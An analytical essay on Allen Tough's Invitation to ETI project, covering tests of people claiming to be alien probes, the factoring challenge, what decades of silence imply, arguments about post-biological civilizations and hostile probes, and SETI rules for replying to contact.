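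On 28 July 2001 the magazine *New Scientist* ran a two-page article about the project, which led to further publicity. Tough's *A Fresh Approach to SETI* reports that about 30 messages claiming to be from ETI arrived within a few weeks, nearly half of the first 65. The three most serious online claims all began between 10 and 15 August. A probe that had been reading the Web since 1996 would not have needed the publicity to find the site, so this timing suggests that the number of claims mostly reflects how many humans had heard of the project.

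Tough answered claimants warmly and asked for evidence that would convince mainstream scientists. Most never wrote again. He planned to bring in an independent team of scientists, sceptics, magicians and computer hackers if anyone passed this first screening, but no one did. Asking for evidence was an easy way to screen out pranksters, but it would also have screened out a real probe that didn't care to prove itself.

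Four claimants received closer attention. The first called himself BadlyDrawnUK and promised to shut down all British television for one minute at 8 p.m. on 15 August 2001. Tough thought he had to check the claim if there was even a 1 per cent chance that it was genuine. He asked seven group members in Britain to watch, and kept the prediction out of the news so that no prankster could read about it and cause the blackout. Before the deadline, the claimant admitted that he was a bored web designer in Birmingham. Even if the screens had gone blank, Tough would still have needed to rule out a human with access to the broadcasting system.

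The second claimant asked for a mathematical test, described below.

"TwelveasOne", who claimed to pass on messages from ETI, was harder to deal with because he offered nothing to test. Tough sent him ten questions about his origins, the galaxy and humanity's future, and thought the answers had "the ring of truth about them". When Tough asked for evidence, TwelveasOne offered ideas, advice and warnings. After three months Tough consulted the group, which unanimously told him to stop writing until he had proof of TwelveasOne's identity. In July 2002 a man wrote that he was the human "channel" for the messages. Tough did not believe the messages came from ETI, but he was still corresponding with the man when Wang wrote her report.

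Tough spent three months on a claimant when the main point in the man's favour was that he sounded wise. Wang says the project was never easily convinced, but that is true only of its conclusions. The case shows why the group's advice was useful. One member, Richard Burke-Ward, warned that our need to project "other-worldliness" onto aliens could make us romanticise or demonise them.

### The man with the implant

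The fourth claim led to a laboratory test. In October 2004 a man whom the investigators call "Adam Adamson" left Tough a voicemail saying he had what the group was looking for. He believed aliens had implanted a transmitter and receiver in his body, and he travelled a long way by bus to have them checked. Richard Factor, president of the SETI League, owned a facility for measuring radio interference from electronic equipment. In *Alien Technology?*, Tough, Factor and Shuch describe the test there on 16 December.

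Factor first scanned a shielded room from 150 kilohertz to 1 gigahertz. He picked up many strong outside signals with the door open, but none above 10 megahertz with it closed. Adamson then went in, and the scan looked the same as it had without him. Because a slow scan might miss a brief pulse, Factor took a faster instrument into the room and scanned up to 2 gigahertz. Adamson held a short-range sensor near the parts of his body where he expected signals, and it also found nothing. To check the equipment, Factor tried three remote-control car keys. Their signals showed up at once, each between 10,000 and 100,000 times stronger than the background noise.

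Adamson's explanation was that ETI disguised its signals as noise. Factor's results counted against this too, because even a transmitter of pure noise would have raised the background level. Adamson also pointed to some brief spikes about ten times stronger than the average noise. Shuch dismissed them as five-standard-deviation events with a high probability of occurring by chance, a claim repeated in Shuch and Tough's *Testing a Claim of Extraterrestrial Technology* (2007). He was right to dismiss the spikes, but his reason was wrong, because a deviation that large occurs only about once in 3.5 million readings if the noise follows a normal distribution. The power of raw radio noise follows an exponential distribution, so a reading ten times the average occurs about once in 22,000, and a fast instrument takes that many readings quickly.

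Adamson wanted several more months of testing, but the investigators declined. He never sent the comments they had invited. Shuch and Tough concluded that they were unlikely to test more unconventional claims without a compelling reason, though they worried that too much caution could make them miss a real contact. Factor had warned beforehand that even if he detected a signal, he could not tell whether aliens had sent it.

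### The factoring test

The claimant whom Wang calls "the Prime Number Guy" wrote on 15 August 2001 and asked for a test rigorous enough to convince mainstream science. Davies and Norris suggested a test based on prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard and gets much harder as the number of digits grows. Factoring is an attractive test of superhuman ability because the examiner can instantly check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves.

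Tough found two primes on the Web and sent the claimant their product. He believed that the computers of 2001 could factor a number of about 80 digits, but that none could factor one of about 110 digits. The claimant factored a number of 40 to 50 digits in a few hours but did not factor a second one, which was presumably in the range of 100 to 120 digits that Tough had in mind. The claimant then admitted he was a bored programmer in New Orleans.

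Tough's limit was at least nine years out of date. In 1992, Arjen Lenstra and Mark Manasse had factored RSA-110, a 110-digit number published as a challenge. In 1999, a team led by Herman te Riele factored RSA-155, a 155-digit number. By 2001, a patient programmer with a few ordinary computers could probably have factored a 110-digit number. Wang writes that solving the first number made the claimant seem worth pursuing, but a home computer could have solved it in minutes.

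Tough's choice of primes was another weakness. Wang worried that someone might have hacked his home computer and seen which ones he looked up, and suggested using public computers in future. But a cheat who guessed that the primes came from a published list could have tried dividing their product by each number on it. Generating new random primes on an offline computer would have been safer. If their product had 300 digits, no publicly known method or machine of 2001 could have factored it.

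Tough's *Public Communication in Close-Up Contact* (2004) suggested that a probe might establish its origin by giving us new scientific knowledge. Human-built AI can now produce such knowledge too, so it is much weaker evidence of an alien sender. An emailed proof of a major theorem is now much more likely to come from a person using AI than from a probe. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

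Asking a respondent to show where it is would be more informative. In 2008 a reader of Centauri Dreams suggested asking any extraterrestrial intelligence nearby to produce a flash as bright as the star Vega, at an agreed moment, from at least 63 miles above the SETI Institute in California. Humans could do this with a satellite, but astronomers could check whether a satellite was there.

### What thirty years of silence tells us

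Suppose that, before the project started, there was a chance p that a probe was here. Suppose also that a probe, if present, had a chance a of sending a reply by now that people would recognise. After no such reply, the chance that a probe is here is p(1 − a)/(1 − pa). Starting from 10 per cent, which is only an example, the results are:

| Chance that a probe would have replied | Chance that a probe is here, after silence |
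|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The lack of a reply is strong evidence against a probe only if a probe would almost certainly have answered. That seems unlikely, because the probe must still work, use the Web, find the invitation and want to talk, and its reply must reach someone who takes it seriously. If each of these five conditions has a 50 per cent chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of a recognised reply is about 3 per cent. An initial estimate of 10 per cent that a probe is present would then fall only to 9.7 per cent.

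The website is a good test only for a probe that a friendly invitation could persuade to reply. Tough accepted that a probe might instead ignore us whatever we do, or wait until we are ready.

Some signatories doubted that a probe would reply. *The Amsterdam Gathering*, by Vulpetti, Santoli and colleagues, describes a 1999 meeting at which Giovanni Vulpetti said that he would stay silent in the probe's place. Any researchers he contacted would eventually tell others, he argued, and that would put the mission at risk. Some participants thought ETI would not be clever enough to surf the Web, while others worried that it would be too clever to find us interesting. Tough expected at least some ETI to fall between these extremes.

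More explanations came from a meeting two years later, described in Harrison's *The 2001 Santa Clara Gathering*. Gerald Nordley suggested that a probe studying an immature species would ruin its research by making contact. Chris Jones proposed that it might need permission from home. If so, the project has not run long enough to tell us much. Thirty years is enough for a request and an answer to travel at light speed only if home is within 15 light-years. A probe from 100 light-years away that asked in 1996 would have to wait until 2196. Tough, however, expected a probe to make its own decisions, so it would not need to wait for permission.

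The silence is more damaging to the claim the project was meant to test. In 2002 Tough hypothesized that a very clever probe is listening in on us and "will respond to an appropriate invitation". If he meant that a probe would answer this invitation within 30 years, the hypothesis has failed, unless someone overlooked a genuine reply. But he specified an "appropriate" invitation, so the silence could be blamed on the invitation instead.

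Tough listed features that might affect the response, including the number and status of the people issuing the invitation, its tone, its languages and the benefits it offered. He also considered other media, such as rooftop displays and television advertisements. He acknowledged that he had made only minor changes and had not systematically tested any of these variables. It would have been hard to learn much from such tests, because if no version got a reply there would be nothing to compare, and a probe that had been watching all along would remember the earlier versions.

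### Is it dangerous to ask?

In his answers to common questions, Tough wrote that the invitation's dangers "have been demonstrated to be negligible", citing a rating of 2 out of 10 on the San Marino Scale. The project was rating itself on a scale that its principal investigator, Shuch, had helped develop. The list of papers in Invitation to ETI's *Articles for Further Study* shows that he worked on the scale with the Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár.

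The scale is also a poor measure of this kind of risk. Almár and Shuch designed it for messages sent from Earth to other stars, and it scores them partly on signal strength. A web page hardly makes Earth more visible from another star, so a low score is unsurprising. Any danger here would come from a probe that has already found us.

A better argument that the risk is small is that a hostile probe in our solar system would already know where we are and would not need an invitation to attack. Jones's list of reasons for silence included preparation for a surprise invasion, but a website would be unlikely to affect such a plan much.

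But Tough hoped that the invitation would persuade a silent probe to speak. If it can do that, it can also cause whatever harm follows from contact, even with a friendly probe. Tough expected some harm. The invitation mentions a media frenzy, religious quarrels and struggles between governments, and at the 2001 meeting he spoke of "general hell" in the first few weeks. He believed that the long-term benefits would far outweigh this, but the San Marino rating does not support that judgment about contact.

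## What would contact with an intelligent machine be like, and who should answer it?

The people who signed the Invitation wanted a conversation, and Tough expected the other party to be a machine. Our own space probes follow instructions and send back data, but Tough thought that the ones we eventually send to other stars might each be a self-contained "scientist/explorer/diplomat", and that older civilizations could probably make smart probes easily. In his 2000 essay, he wrote that once machine intelligence takes over its own evolution, each machine may far surpass any human individual or organisation. He called all such machines "probes" for convenience, whether or not they had merged with living beings, though they would be more like members of a civilization than its instruments.

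### Dick's post-biological universe

The historian of science Steven Dick extended this idea in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), arguing that we may live in a post-biological universe, where most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood into artificial intelligence.

He began by estimating how old intelligence could be. The universe is 13.7 billion years old, and he assumed that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, roughly as on Earth, it first appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our galaxy, it could be four or five billion years old.

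Dick then asked how long a technological civilization lasts. Our only example has had radio for about a century, so we know only that the answer is at least 100 years. He saw no firm upper limit. An impact that could bring down a civilization might come every 300,000 years, but a civilization that had spread into space could survive one.

He called his last step the Intelligence Principle. He argued that any society that can improve its intelligence will do so, or refuse "at its own peril". Because brains evolve slowly and technology develops quickly, he expected machines to take over within about a thousand years of a society's first electronic computers.

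Dick concluded that only one civilization in a million is biological by comparing a biological stage of a thousand years with a total lifetime of a billion. Nobody knows whether civilizations last that long, but most would still be non-biological if their lifetimes were much shorter. About one in a thousand would be biological at any given time if civilizations lasted a million years, and one in ten if they lasted 10,000.

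The Intelligence Principle is harder to defend. Dick admitted that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and that we cannot predict even how our own culture will evolve. His principle is plausible where societies compete, because a society that refuses to build better minds may lose to one that builds them. A civilization without rivals could refuse for a very long time. A society could also build intelligent machines and continue living alongside them.

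Tough's hypothesis doesn't depend on the probe's makers being machines. A biological civilization would probably also send machines on journeys that last thousands of years, just as we have sent machines to every planet in the solar system. So if a probe is here, it is probably a machine.

Dick's argument gives more support to the idea that a probe is watching us than to the idea that it wants to talk. He listed Tough's small probes among the ways machines might explore the galaxy, and he expected them to study emerging cultures "incessantly". But he doubted that they would want to send signals to "embryonic biologicals like humans", and thought they would prefer to receive messages. He also warned that their minds might be too different from ours for any communication.

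The astronomer Seth Shostak had already suggested in 1998 that intelligent machines might exist between the stars, and that radio telescopes should therefore try some unconventional targets. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), the cosmologist Martin Rees made an argument much like Dick's. He expected the organic stage of a technological civilization to last a few centuries and the machine stage to last billions of years, so we would be very unlikely to catch one while it was still organic. He thought the machine might be a single mind instead of a society, and that any signal we picked up would probably be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of something far beyond our comprehension.

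Understanding a message is a bigger problem for radio SETI than for Tough's hypothesis. We have to interpret a distant signal without help, while a probe that had studied us for years could write in plain English. Its answers would still be simplified for our benefit, and we would have no way to check what it had left out.

### What Tough took from it

Dick first presented his argument to the SETI League's conference in April 2002, and Tough wrote a response for the same proceedings. Tough (2002), in *Post-biological Implications for SETI*, drew five conclusions:

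1. Society should immediately triple its total support for SETI.
2. Astronomers should point their telescopes at other places besides stars and planets.
3. SETI researchers should study the far future of AI and robotics, and rethink what they are looking for.
4. They should look for probes in the solar system.
5. They should issue friendly invitations and prepare for contact.

The second and third follow fairly directly from Dick's argument, but the first does not. Dick thought that a post-biological universe might greatly reduce standard SETI programmes' chances of success, which would be a reason to change how the money is spent before tripling it.

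In the fourth, Tough wrote that if super-smart machines began sending probes long ago, at least one has "presumably" reached our planet or solar system. Dick's argument can't support that, because it concerns what other civilizations are like if they exist, and Dick said it assumes nothing new about how many there are.

Tough's reason for the fifth was that ETI is unlikely to make contact if it foresees that contact might harm us. This assumes that ETI cares whether we are harmed.

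### Is an older intelligence a kinder one?

In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* (1986), Tough proposed that advanced beings follow a "cardinal principle" of avoiding unnecessary harm and interference. They would make an exception only for a civilization that was about to attack and posed an immediate threat to an advanced species. He thought they would probably also help us, perhaps by jamming the launch signals if a nuclear war were about to begin. He also thought some might threaten severe punishment to force us to give up our most dangerous habits.

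Tough reached these conclusions partly by role play. At home, he tape-recorded two meetings of imaginary extraterrestrials, speaking all the parts himself. He then held two more meetings at the University of Toronto, one with about 40 undergraduates and one with about ten graduate students. Role play is a reasonable way to come up with possibilities, which was his aim in the two meetings at home, but we can't learn from it which possibilities are likely, because all the participants were human.

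Tough thought even kindly aliens would have other priorities. If humanity destroyed itself, they might be about as upset as we would be if the whales died out or Toronto sank into Lake Ontario. He estimated about a one in four chance of significant contact or help within 30 years. That period ended in 2016 with no confirmed contact. By 2000 he sounded less certain of the aliens' character. He suggested that super-smart machines might be "wise, ethical, and altruistic", but put a question mark after the words.

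He was right to add it, because intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. A civilization that has survived for a million years has presumably learned not to destroy itself, so its members can probably cooperate with one another, but we can infer little from this about how they treat strangers. Dick thought that immortal machines would have the capacity for "great good or evil", and that how they used it would depend on their values, as it does for humans.

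Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, gives a reason to expect worse. An agent needs to survive and acquire resources whatever it ultimately wants, so Lane argues that any rational civilization has reason to gather information about inhabited planets, hide while doing so, and remove potential rivals before they become dangerous.

The case for removing rivals rests on three claims. Civilizations that evolved on different planets would find it hard to understand or trust each other. A harmless civilization can become dangerous quickly, as human technology did in about 300 years. And whoever strikes first has a huge advantage, because the victim may not know the attacker exists. The case for hiding is that knowing a rival's plans is more useful if the rival doesn't know you know them, and that contact would change the culture under study.

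Lane has to explain why we are still alive, since a civilization that cared only about its own safety could have sent probes to destroy all potential rivals before they developed advanced technology. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth and we have never hidden, so Lane infers that no ancient civilization has carried out this policy. He proposes that a probe would keep watching us as long as our information was worth more to it than the danger we posed. After that it would "terminate" us, meaning do whatever removes the threat, up to and including driving us extinct.

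This shows that an agent would have a reason to act in these ways, but not that it would do so. An agent that valued other minds would also have a strong reason not to destroy them. Attacking is risky as well, because it might reveal the attacker to someone older and stronger. Lane accepts that this risk could lead civilizations that arose later to hide instead.

Some of Lane's premises even support Tough's position. Lane thinks an advanced civilization could make any material goods at home for less than it would cost to bring them from another star. It would want only information from Earth, and a living civilization keeps producing more. So even a selfish probe has a reason to leave us alone while we are harmless.

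So far, we couldn't tell Tough's helper from Lane's spy, because both would have been silent and done us no obvious harm. A friendly message wouldn't show which one we had met, because Lane's probe might deceive us. In his 1998 draft rules for contact, Tough told researchers to presume that a probe was friendly, or at least peaceful, unless its behaviour clearly showed otherwise. That presumption would set a sensible tone for a first exchange, but it would be a poor reason to do what the probe asked.

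### Two rules that fit a probe and one that does not

SETI researchers already had voluntary rules for a detection. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), a discoverer should verify the evidence before announcing it and share the data with other scientists. Nobody should respond to "a signal or other evidence" until international consultations have taken place.

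The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics later proposed a procedure for those consultations in its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). The United Nations space committee and other organisations would discuss whether to send a message and what to put in it. The General Assembly would then consider making the decision, and any message would go out on behalf of all humankind.

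Tough thought verifying first and sharing the data were good rules for a probe too, but he objected to the ban on replying for two main reasons. The committee had planned for exchanges "separated by many years", but a nearby probe could answer within minutes and might take weeks of silence as unfriendly or hostile. He also argued that people might have to talk to a probe to find out whether it was real. The only alternative he saw was to capture it and determine where its parts came from, which he expected no SETI scientist to favour.

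The first reason is weak. A probe that had read our news for years would know that the United Nations works slowly, and if it had already waited for centuries, it could probably wait a few more weeks. The second reason is much stronger, especially if the probe makes contact by email. Astronomers can check a radio signal by pointing another telescope at its source, but with an email they may have little evidence besides the sender's answers.

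Tough wanted the academy to state that both documents apply only to signals from many light-years away. A subcommittee informally accepted the distinction at a meeting in Turin in 1997 but did not adopt a formal position.

### Tough's own procedure

Tough drafted a separate set of rules, in four stages, for the case in which a probe that can read a human language sends a message to a SETI researcher.

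| Stage | Who is in charge | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The researcher | Publish the procedures and ask colleagues around the world for criticism |
| Technical arrangements | The researcher | Exchange short, friendly messages; agree on evidence and security |
| Authenticity | Experts from at least three or four countries | The researcher joins the team but does not chair it or vote |
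| Worldwide dialogue | At most 20 people from at least five nations | Complete the selection within seven days; possible review after eight months |

In the second stage, the researcher would ask the probe whether it could protect itself and its messages from any human attack. If it couldn't, they would negotiate security arrangements. The expert team would confirm the probe's origin only if the evidence left virtually no doubt. Governments could provide security for the dialogue that followed but could not censor it.

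The plan for choosing the final committee is the weakest part. Tough named seven possible selectors, including UNESCO, the United Nations secretariat and "a global news organization". To qualify, an organisation had to have prepared in advance and had to guarantee funding for 12 months. If none qualified, the researcher would choose the committee in consultation with the project's own advisory panel. This was the likely outcome, since Tough said that major international organisations had little interest in contact. He also suggested that a probe might pick a researcher who had invited it, and he had issued such an invitation himself. Under his plan, this researcher would have no vote on whether the probe was real, but could end up choosing who would run humanity's side of the conversation.

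In June 1998 Tough added notes that cast doubt on much of the draft. He wrote that a probe thousands of years ahead of us might have its own ideas about how to prove its identity and begin a dialogue, so humans might have much less control than his procedures implied. He now thought the emphasis on authenticity was probably unnecessary. An adviser had told him that a truly advanced ETI would make its authenticity obvious without anyone asking.

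If that is right, Tough loses his best argument for replying early, because nobody would need to question the probe to verify it. But a rule about evidence is still useful against human impostors, and Tough kept asking claimants for proof after he wrote the notes. Human rules can also stop people from attacking a probe or keeping its messages secret, even if the probe decides everything else.

Around 2004 Tough and Wang, in *Communicating with ETI*, called both declarations out of date. They wanted the academy's SETI group to write a single new set of rules for all communication with ETI, near or far. If the group declined, they proposed a new Human-ETI Communication Council with two members from each of 12 organisations. These included the SETI Institute, the Invitation to ETI and the British UFO Research Association, but no United Nations body. The council would have been quicker to consult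 than the General Assembly, but its members would mostly have represented people already keen on contact.

### The 2026 Declaration

The academy shortened and updated the Declaration in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that the rule on replies was still under debate in 2025. Their October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 version, and the August 2025 draft offered a milder alternative. The final text states firmly that nobody should reply while consultations are under way.

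When the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced the new Declaration in June, it said the decision to reply "belongs to all of humanity". It also said the update had involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) deals with nearby objects more clearly than the 1989 version. It lists artefacts as a kind of technosignature (observable evidence of alien technology), so it covers a probe that astronomers find on an asteroid. It excludes unidentified phenomena in Earth's atmosphere. An email from a probe is harder to classify, because the rules are for searches "based on astronomy and related disciplines".

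The academy did not add the exception Tough wanted, but it did narrow the rule. The 1989 version banned any response to a signal or other evidence. The new one applies after a "confirmed detection", and the academy doesn't say whether researchers may question a suspected probe before then. It recommends verifying a detection through independent observations with different instruments, but doesn't address a probe that can communicate. Read literally, the rule would let a researcher converse with a suspected probe, but the researcher would have to stop replying once the detection was confirmed.

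Messages sent before any confirmed detection fall outside the Declaration, so the Invitation does not break it. But if a probe answered and convinced everyone, the ban would apply to humanity's next message. Nobody knows how long the ban would last. In both 1989 and 2026, the academy left the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement.

The two main reasons to wait before replying to ETI are that a reply might reveal us to someone dangerous and that no individual has the right to speak for everyone. The first carries little weight if a probe is already here and reading our messages, but the second applies equally to a probe and a distant star. A reasonable compromise would let a verification team ask whatever it needed to establish the probe's origin and keep a full record for later publication, while anything said on humanity's behalf would wait for the consultations. But the probe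 might not wait. If it can use email, it can write to anyone, and the Declaration guides only people who take part in SETI.
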